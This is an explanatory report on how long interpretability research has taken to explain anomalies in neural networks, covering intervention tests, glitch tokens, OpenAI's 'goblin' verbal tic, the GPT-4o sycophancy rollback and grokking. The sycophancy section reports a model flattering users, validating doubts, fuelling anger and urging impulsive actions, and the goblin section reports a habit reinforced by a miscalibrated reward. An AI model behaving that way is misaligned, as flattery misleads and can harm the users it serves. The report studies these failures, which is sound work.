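# The track record of interpretability research: how long explanations took, how complete they were, and what the published record leaves out

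## What counts as an anomaly, and when is it explained?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that looks for answers in a network's internal computations, not only in its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

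An anomaly is a behaviour or internal pattern of a trained network that its makers or observers did not expect and could not at first explain. For example, CLIP is an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If somebody sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP is liable to classify the apple as a phone. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) notes that ordinary reliability testing gave no warning of this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which allowed them to explain and predict the mistake.

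Both halves of the definition matter. A model's wrong answer to a hard exam question is not an anomaly, because everybody expects some wrong answers. An odd reply is not an anomaly either if the model's developers can explain it within hours. What counts as an anomaly also depends on who is looking and when, so two careful people could draw up different lists. Kästner and Crook similarly treat the opacity of AI systems as relative to what somebody knows and wants to know at a given time.

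Companies, regulators and users would like to know whether the record so far gives them reason to expect that ongoing research will explain the next baffling thing a large model does. To answer that, we have to decide what counts as an explanation and when it arrived, and both decisions leave more room for choice than one might think.

### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. It takes numbers that represent the input, multiplies and adds them using its own stored numbers, called parameters, and passes the results through simple functions. It repeats this layer after layer until it produces numbers that represent the output. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, over a great many examples, so that the outputs score better. A trained network is the network with the parameter values it has when training ends.

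A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate the model from this surrounding system, which may also include search tools or several models working together. Mechanistic interpretability explains the model, so when a strange reply originates in the surrounding system, which can happen, even the best possible explanation of the model will miss the cause.

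Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. They change with each input, while the parameters stay the same. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has its own running list of activations, which every layer reads from and adds to. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention heads mainly move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. Other blocks work on each position separately, and often transform features or retrieve facts. Because every part adds its output to the same running list, researchers can split the total into each part's contribution.

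Anyone who has a network's parameters can record every number in it exactly and repeat any run, but knowing all the numbers is not the same as understanding the network. A whole language model could be written as one enormous formula, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls such a description useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a particular context. To explain that, researchers need larger units than single numbers.

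A feature is such a unit. It is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing its activation also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, we can fairly say that the neuron represents blue. Real neurons are rarely this specific. Many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers often look for a feature in a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the property in the world and sometimes for the thing inside the model that represents it.

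A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. One well-studied circuit detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and nobody designed it as a separate part.

### How an intervention test works

Proposing a role for a component is easy. A common method is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often produces a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. They regard any such description as a hypothesis until someone has checked it, and say interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

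The check that matters most is the intervention test: change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose a language model reads a letter that mentions Ingrid Berg near the top and breaks off, some paragraphs later, after the word "Ingrid". The model gives "Berg" a probability of 90 per cent. A researcher suspects that one attention head fetches the surname. She switches the head off by replacing its output with its average output on unrelated texts, leaves everything else running, and the probability falls to 18 per cent. Researchers call this an ablation. One of the measures that Barez and colleagues propose, the necessity score, is the share of performance lost:

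necessity = 1 − (performance with the component off ÷ normal performance) = 1 − 18/90 = 0.8

The drop alone could just mean that damaging a network makes it worse. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating randomly chosen components of the same size for comparison. If switching off other heads leaves "Berg" at around 90 per cent, the suspicion about this head is probably right, but the result does not show that the head does the job alone. To test that, the researcher needs to run the opposite experiment, keeping the suspected parts running and neutralising the rest.

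A gentler intervention is to swap activations between two runs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the swapped activations carry information that distinguishes the two prompts. This method can't detect what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer should be a city.

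The work on the curve circuit went much further. Chris Olah and colleagues studied neurons that seemed to detect curves but might have recognised only a limited set of curved objects. They tested the neurons on artificial images and found that fill and colour didn't affect the response. One of them then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the team's account of the circuit, and this version responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that a false account would very probably have failed.

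To count as tested, an explanation needs at least one intervention that came out as it predicted. It can still be partial, leaving out some of the inputs, the size of the effect, the mechanism, or some of the models in which the anomaly occurs. Barez and colleagues count incompleteness among the main limits of mechanistic work, because a researcher who has found one real pathway often cannot tell whether others contribute to the same behaviour. How much of a behaviour an explanation covers is therefore a separate measurement from whether it passed a test.

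### Three answers to "why did the model do that?"

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discusses why GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives a particular answer when it adds two numbers. It points out that the evidence could come from the prompt, the training data, or the mechanism by which the model adds. The prompt shows what triggered the behaviour. For an anomaly, the trigger is usually part of what needs explaining, because people notice the odd behaviour by noticing what triggers it.

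That leaves the training data and the mechanism. Researchers who study animal behaviour have long separated the corresponding questions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished how a behaviour develops over an animal's life from what inside the animal produces it. (He also asked about evolution and function.) *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the distinction to AI, with training data and methods replacing development.

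An answer about the *training cause* identifies the data or reward that led the network to learn the behaviour. Reward is the score that some training methods push a model to increase. Researchers test this kind of answer by changing the data or reward and retraining. An answer about the *mechanism* identifies the internal computation, and researchers test it with ablations and swaps. A *general theory* would explain why networks trained in a given way develop the behaviour, and would predict which other models will develop it.

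The theory is the least developed of these. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue the optimistic case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they call present understanding primitive and say that people still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and the theory they foresee to physics. That theory would deal mostly in coarse, aggregate quantities, so I suspect it could succeed on its own terms and still not explain why a particular model has a particular odd habit.

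An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. In March, users of a chat assistant begin posting screenshots in which it correctly converts miles into kilometres and then adds a remark about sheep. In April, someone guesses that farming text is the cause. In June, the company's engineers trace the remark to 4,000 training conversations from a farm-supply shop and retrain the model without them, and the remarks stop.

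That intervention test establishes the training cause. The mechanism remains unknown, because nobody has found the heads or features that produced the remark. The sheep had also appeared in currency conversions, although the shop's conversations contained none. Deleting the data doesn't explain why a habit learned on one kind of request spreads to another, which would take a general theory.

The company wanted the sheep gone and will say the anomaly is explained, but a researcher who wants to know which other habits might spread has learned rather little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that what counts as a good explanation always depends on what the person asking wants to do with it and how much precision they need. Calling an anomaly "explained" is therefore incomplete without stating the level of explanation.

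We also can't infer the answer at one level from the answer at another. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a model that fails to state a fact. The fact may have been missing from the training data, or the wording of the prompt may have prevented the model from stating it. The user sees the same failure in both cases, but the mechanisms behind it are presumably different.

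### When the clock starts and stops

A time lag needs a start date and an end date. The lag can start when the anomaly first occurs or when somebody first reports it in public. It can end at the first plausible hypothesis, at the first tested explanation, or when an independent group confirms the explanation. Suppose the sheep first appeared in January, according to the company's logs, and an outside group repeated the finding on a different model in December. The lag for the training cause would then be as follows.

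| Clock starts at | Plausible hypothesis (April) | Tested explanation (June) | Independent confirmation (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence (January) | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| First public report (March) | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |

The same events can give a lag of one month or eleven, depending on how the lag is defined. The most workable definition is the time from the first public report of an anomaly to its first tested explanation. In this report, "time lag" means that interval unless otherwise noted.

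Dating an anomaly from its first public report gives a start date that outsiders can check, but it leaves out time spent working in private. The first occurrence would be a more natural start, but it is usually recorded only in private logs or goes unnoticed. For CLIP, Kästner and Crook cite a single 2021 publication for both the trick with the label and the neurons behind it, so the measured delay is zero, however long the research took.

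Proposing a plausible hypothesis is too easy to count as explaining an anomaly, for the reasons Sharkey and colleagues give. Independent confirmation is the safest point at which to call an anomaly explained, but it depends on whether anyone repeats the work, which may have little to do with how hard the anomaly was to explain. The first tested explanation comes between these two and can turn out to be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues list phenomena for which different approaches led to different interpretations, and a later result can cast doubt on an explanation that seemed settled.

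Each level also has its own stopping date. In the invented case, the lag for the training cause is three months. The mechanism is still unexplained, so its lag has only a lower limit, which grows every month. Any estimate of the typical delay has to include open cases like this one, or it will be too short.

### Why a list of solved cases is not enough

Suppose a literature search finds 20 anomalies with tested explanations. The success rate is 80% if researchers tried to explain 25 anomalies, but only 10% if they tried to explain 200. The list of 20 and the time lags calculated from it would be the same in both cases. Estimating the chance that the next anomaly will be explained therefore requires knowing how many anomalies researchers tried to explain, including those where they made no progress and published nothing.

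The literature is not set up to supply that number. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers still seldom evaluate interpretability methods on real tasks that they have not cherry-picked, and worry that this favours methods that work only on simple tasks and in the best case. This is indirect evidence, because it concerns methods rather than anomalies, but researchers are probably at least as selective when choosing which puzzles to write up. Barez and colleagues ask authors to report failure cases and unexplained behaviours alongside their favourable results. That would help document failures within published projects, but abandoned projects would still be missing from the record.

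Even a complete count of attempts would answer only part of the question, because researchers never try to explain some anomalies. The chance that research explains a given anomaly is the chance that somebody tries, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they do. If researchers take up 40 per cent of reported anomalies and explain half of those, they explain one reported anomaly in five. They might not explain half of the other 60 per cent if they tried, because researchers can choose their problems and may have chosen the ones that looked tractable.

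## How long did strange outputs from language models take to explain?

Users discover some strange outputs during ordinary use. For three such cases, all in OpenAI's models, public records date both the first complaints and an explanation. One took about a week to explain, another about half a year, and the oldest more than a year, though part of it still appears to be unexplained. People wrote a lot about these cases because they were funny or embarrassing, so they aren't representative of strange outputs in general.

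### Glitch tokens

At the start of February 2023, people were asking language models, for fun, to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a Twitter thread of 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, very reliably answered "distribute", while an older model answered "disperse".

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, gave the first full account within two weeks. They had found such strings by accident while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token in its vocabulary. They had sorted the embeddings into clusters of related words and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".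 They learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, and its answers made no sense.

They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, and set aside the ones it repeated correctly. They gave ChatGPT the remaining few thousand in lists of fifty, and it failed to repeat 374. Most of those were fragments that a model tends to complete, such as "ignty", which came back as "sovereignty". About 133 produced stranger replies. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". The GPT-3 version replied with excuses ("I can't hear you"), unrelated words spelled out, or insults. For one string it alternated between "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", at a setting where the same prompt should always give the same reply.

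In the same post, Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model, often from different text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer tokens, so a username that occurs thousands of times in the tokenizer's text can get its own token. If that username hardly appears in the model's training text, training hardly adjusts the token's embedding, and the model never learns how to use the token. Many of the strings looked as if they came from shopping sites, game logs and Reddit, text that OpenAI might well have filtered out before training the model.

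Readers soon added supporting detail. A commenter under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found one web page that listed " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several of the other names, which belonged to people who count upwards on a Reddit forum, one number per post.

A good hypothesis was public almost at once. OpenAI also acted quickly, and by 14 February ChatGPT appeared to handle the strings normally, although other OpenAI models still misbehaved. The lag would be under two weeks if it were measured to that fix, but nobody had yet tested the hypothesis, and another one proposed with it was already in doubt. Rumbelow and Watkins had suspected that the odd tokens sat close to the centre of all the embeddings. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), confirmed this for GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens lay about as far from the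 centre as any others. That model could also repeat 43 of 85 odd tokens from examples, while the other two could repeat only 18 and 17. All three repeated at least 82 of 100 ordinary words.

### Testing the explanation across models

In May 2024, Land and Bartolo published *Fishing for Magikarp*, a systematic search of 24 models with publicly downloadable parameters for under-trained tokens, meaning tokens that were rare or absent in a model's training text.

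They began with the parameters. Most of these models use separate embeddings for reading and producing a token. If a token never occurs in the training text, only weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each training step, changes its reading embedding. Unseen tokens therefore tend to end up with reading embeddings close to zero, so a very short one is a sign that the model may never have seen the token in training.

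Some models use one table for both jobs, and there the sign is a direction. At every step, training lowers the score of all the tokens that would have been the wrong answer. Tokens that are never the right answer get pushed the same way every time, so their embeddings come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens they knew to be unused, called the result u, and measured how far each token's embedding E pointed away from it:

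distance = 1 − (E · u) ÷ (‖E‖ × ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Tokens with the smallest distances are suspect.

Next they tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of each model's vocabulary, using repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token nearly certain to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 per cent. They found such tokens in every model, typically making up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

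To tie this to training data they needed a model whose data they could count, and such models are scarce. The makers of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provided token counts. The warning signs tracked how often a token had occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompt test on 49,575 OLMo tokens, 191 failed, and the most suspicious 2 per cent contained 175 of those. (Their main table puts the second figure at 178.)

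That is strong evidence, but a direct intervention test would train a model twice, once with the missing strings put back, to see whether the glitches disappear. Land and Bartolo didn't do that, but developers had unintentionally run a rough version of it by reusing old tokenizers on new data.

| Vocabulary | Model | Relation of model's data to tokenizer's data | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
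| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Same developer | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Different developer, different data | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | Different developer, different data | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | Different data | 178 / 993 |

Among models that share the GPT-NeoX vocabulary, the count rises from 10 to 178 when the training data changes, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts. The models also differ in other ways, including size and how their developers applied weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. Still, a false hypothesis would be fairly unlikely to match both this result and the OLMo count. If these two results are accepted as a test, the time lag for the training cause is 15 months, from February 2023 to May 2024.

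The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", failed the prompt test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, the model OpenAI built the vocabulary for.

### Where the strings came from

In September 2024 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Rumbelow and Watkins had posted, published a catalogue that used training data to investigate the puzzle. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so the contributor used OpenWebText, an imitation built by volunteers. The contributor converted all 20,610 files into tokens, recorded which tokens occurred in which files, and read the surrounding text.

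This search found nearly all the origins that Rumbelow and Watkins had left open. "UCHIJ" came from Minecraft crash reports, and "cffff" from codes that colour the text in World of Warcraft chat. Long runs of garbled accented letters came overwhelmingly from one website with a few corrupted comments. " practition" puzzled people because it looks like ordinary English. Byte-pair encoding had created it as a step towards " practitioner" and then kept it in the vocabulary, where it was almost never used. Only two strings, both rows of question marks and hyphens, remained untraced.

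The contributor also disputed the idea that OpenAI had excluded most of these strings from training. Some, such as "EStreamFrame", were missing from OpenWebText, but many appeared there in small numbers. One token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, a full stop followed by an opening bracket, occurred in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, so rarity alone can't explain its behavior. The contributor proposed instead that a model learns to ignore tokens that don't help it predict what comes next, whether they are rare or just uninformative. On this account, a request to repeat such a token asks the model to use something it has learned to ignore.

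The disagreement with Land and Bartolo is smaller than it may sound, because their term "under-trained" covers tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from the training data. The skipping idea goes further because it is a claim about what happens inside the model. The evidence for it was a set of GPT-2 completions consistent with it. The contributor mentioned plans to examine the effect with interpretability tools, but the catalogue contains no intervention on the model's internals. OpenWebText is also only a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and is weak evidence of what GPT-3 was trained on.

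### Why "distribute"?

All this explains why certain tokens cause trouble. It doesn't explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" produced "distribute" and not some other word.

Part of the behaviour has a tentative explanation. If the output embeddings of unused tokens share a direction, a model can give all of them very low scores at once, which would explain why it cannot output them. Land and Bartolo called this a working hypothesis and left it to interpretability researchers to refine. The hypothesis does not explain which substitutes the models produce. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15 per cent of many thousands of GPT-3 replies contained the fragment " newcom", which the models could repeat without difficulty. They suspected that the fragment held an unusual position among GPT-3's embeddings, but OpenAI had not published those embeddings, and GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the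 effect.

In the Twitter thread of 2 February, somebody had already asked how similar the embeddings of " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute" were. Comparing them was a sensible place to start and would have taken a minute with the model's parameters, but nobody outside OpenAI had them.

The rest is guesswork. The reply "182" to the name of a man who counts numbers on Reddit looks like a clue but could be a coincidence. The September 2024 catalogue included, as a joke, a theory that the sinister replies imitate the SCP stories, online horror fiction in which black bars cover names and other details. It gave the theory less than a 1 per cent chance of mattering much, though a reader who prompted a model with black bars did get fragments in that style.

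The particular replies therefore appear to be unexplained more than three and a half years after the first reports. They may remain so, because outsiders can't reproduce an anomaly or intervene on it once a company changes or withdraws the model. ChatGPT's replies changed from week to week even before the patch. For example, " Smartstocks" came back first as "Followers", then as "406", and then not at all. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) lists a post subtitled "The final days of open GPT-3 research".

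### The goblins

OpenAI's second case began after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few outputs asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and nobody was very worried.

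They became hard to ignore a few months later, with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes users who complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and published an explanation on 29 April 2026, based on four kinds of evidence.

The first lead came from usage logs. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times the rate in other responses. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

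That left open whether the instruction was causing the goblins directly or training had built up the habit. OpenAI had trained the personality with reinforcement learning, which uses a reward. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

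The comparison usefully holds the task constant, but the rest of the answer can still vary. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more whimsical overall, and that whimsy may have raised the reward. A sharper test would replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and score it again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The 76.2 per cent figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

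The model also mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy, even though the reward had applied only under the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI tracked the mentions over the course of training with and without that instruction and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without it was much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. Some third influence on both settings could have produced the same pattern, but OpenAI also described a plausible route for the transfer. Developers reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training, so a habit that was once rewarded can end up in the examples from which the next version learns.

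The last piece of evidence came from the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model. A search found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were not part of the pattern.

### Did OpenAI test its explanation?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell, as predicted. This intervention confirmed that the personality was responsible for many of the mentions. It couldn't confirm the role of the reward, because it left the model itself unchanged and only removed the setting in which it mentioned goblins most often.

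OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that the habit had entered the training examples, and it shows that removing the original setting was not enough. In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 to limit its mentions of goblins. The April account doesn't include results from a model trained from the start without the reward, which would be the most direct evidence for the cause.

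In a discussion of OpenAI's account, one reader pointed out another gap by asking why goblin mentions had initially increased under the Nerdy personality. A reward can only strengthen something the model already does sometimes, so a full explanation has to cover where the first goblins came from as well as why the reward scored them highly. Another reader had suggested that they came from a post by a well-known AI blogger, who called GPT-5 his "research goblin". The first reader found this plausible, but withdrew support on learning that people had apparently noticed goblins as early as April 2025, months before the post.

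The objection still holds even though that theory failed. OpenAI found where the habit developed, which was what it needed to know to stop it. Explaining why a reward for nerdiness gave higher scores for mentioning goblins would require studying whatever produced the scores, which OpenAI's account doesn't discuss.

The reported April 2025 sightings also affect how long the explanation took. OpenAI accepts that the pattern "may have started earlier" than November. It published its explanation five to six months after its own first clear sighting, which was an internal check. The goblin complaints it describes came with GPT-5.4, perhaps two months before publication. If the claims about April 2025 are right, the explanation took a year. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was in use that early.

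### The flattering update

In its account of the goblins, OpenAI contrasted the creatures' slow spread with faults that appear suddenly and can be traced to a specific change. A year earlier, it had dealt with a fault much closer to the second kind.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The release note, quoted by BGR, mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users found that the model praised nearly anything they told it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon admitted that it "glazes [flatters] too much", The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

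By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* then announced the rollback. A copy on the company's developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates the statement to 29 April and briefly explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Willison (2025) called this statement "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

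According to the May account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

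The episode took eight days from release to explanation. It was fast because OpenAI had a short list of the changes between the old and new versions. Restoring the old version also served as an intervention test, and OpenAI reported that more balanced answers returned once the update was removed.

But the test covers only the update as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs data, the memory changes or anything else in the bundle contributed. Separating the effects of just the three changes OpenAI names would mean training up to eight versions, with every combination of changes switched on or off, and comparing how flattering their responses are. OpenAI reports no such experiment, and rightly says only that each change "may have played a part". The update's role was tested within days, but the 2 May account of the reward's role is a well-informed hypothesis.

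It's also debatable how much of a surprise this was. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, though they didn't expect this update to cause it. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because its other measurements looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

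### Looking inside the model or looking through the records

Researchers looked inside a model in only one of the three cases, the glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by inspecting a model's embeddings, which are parameters, and Land and Bartolo turned the same kind of inspection into a reliable detector. This supports internal analysis, since nobody would have found hundreds of obscure strings in 24 models by chatting with them. But the explanation the detector supports is about training data. None of these investigations used ablations or activation swaps.

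The published accounts of OpenAI's two inquiries describe no analysis of the models' internals. Staff compared versions, counted words in logs, scored answers and searched training examples. That was probably the right choice, because a company that wants to get rid of a habit needs to know which data or reward to remove, and it can learn this more directly from records than from activations. But neither case is much evidence about whether mechanistic interpretability could have solved the problem. It might have helped with the questions that are still open, such as what linked " SolidGoldMagikarp" to "distribute".

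Outsiders are in a different position, because most of the useful records are private.

| Finding | What it required | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Odd tokens have unusual embeddings | Model parameters | For GPT-2 and GPT-J, but not GPT-3 |
| Tokens that fail were rare in training | Counts from the training text | For OLMo, and for few other models |
| Most goblins came from one personality | Usage logs | No |
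| The Nerdy reward scored creature words higher | Training answers and their scores | No |
| A bundle of changes made GPT-4o flatter users | The list of changes in the update | Only once OpenAI described them |

Strange tokens were easier to explain when developers published their data. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, released the text used to train its tokenizer. This let Land and Bartolo trace several strange tokens to a single file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect, and others to one document that repeated a run of dummy Latin. With closed models, they could only enter suspicious strings and observe the output. Because OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, they could still show that its models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings, but they could not check how often they appeared in the training data.

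An outsider in early 2026 could have noticed the goblins and guessed that the Nerdy personality was involved by switching it on and off. They could not have examined the reward. OpenAI did publish a command that removes the anti-goblin instruction from Codex, so anyone can check that GPT-5.5 has the habit, but they would need the training answers and the scores to check where it came from. Until OpenAI releases those, outsiders can independently confirm its explanation only by producing a similar habit in another model.

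## How long did surprises found in experiments take to explain?

Researchers found the next anomalies in their own experiments, mostly on small or publicly downloadable models. Investigating them didn't require a company's private logs, and anyone with modest equipment could retrain the small networks and intervene on them. This should make explanation faster, and parts of each anomaly did get a tested explanation fairly soon, but other parts are still disputed.

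| Anomaly | First public report | First hypothesis | First tested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | May 2021 | By January 2022 | August 2022 (what the network learns); October 2022 (why it learns it late) |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 (training data, in part); June 2025 (mechanism) |
| Attention sinks | June 2019, or September 2023 under that name | June 2019 | June 2023 |
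| Repeated-word breakdown | November 2023 | November 2023 | March 2025 |

### Grokking

Neural networks often memorise their training examples, and further training then normally brings only small improvements on new examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2021, described small networks that improved dramatically on new examples when training continued after memorisation.

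The longer version, *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), used tables of simple operations, such as division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The team trained a small transformer on some of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

The network trained on half the division table and answered nearly all of those questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its answers on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The team called this late generalisation "grokking".

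The report also contained two good clues. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes the team tried. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers tended to lie on a circle.

### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda and Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an account of what such a network computes, on 15 August 2022, 15 months after the workshop. Nanda, Chan and colleagues followed with a fuller version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in January 2023. They had trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

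A clock face shows the idea with smaller numbers. Modulo 12, 10 + 5 = 3. Each number gets an angle of 30 degrees per step, so 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine:

10 → (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87)

5 → (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

To add the angles, it can use two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0

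sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, which is 3 on the clock. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same place.

The network then turns the point into an answer by giving each candidate c a score, cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. In the example, 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a mistake. To help prevent this, the network adds the scores from a second circle at frequency 5, where each step is 150 degrees instead of 30 and neighbouring numbers are far apart.

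| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 or 11 | 8 or 10 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

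The intervention tests supported the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output significantly increased its loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the hidden layer to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

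They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. Such formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well. The paper claims to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but Nanda conceded in a review he later added to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that they hadn't fully understood some details of even this model.

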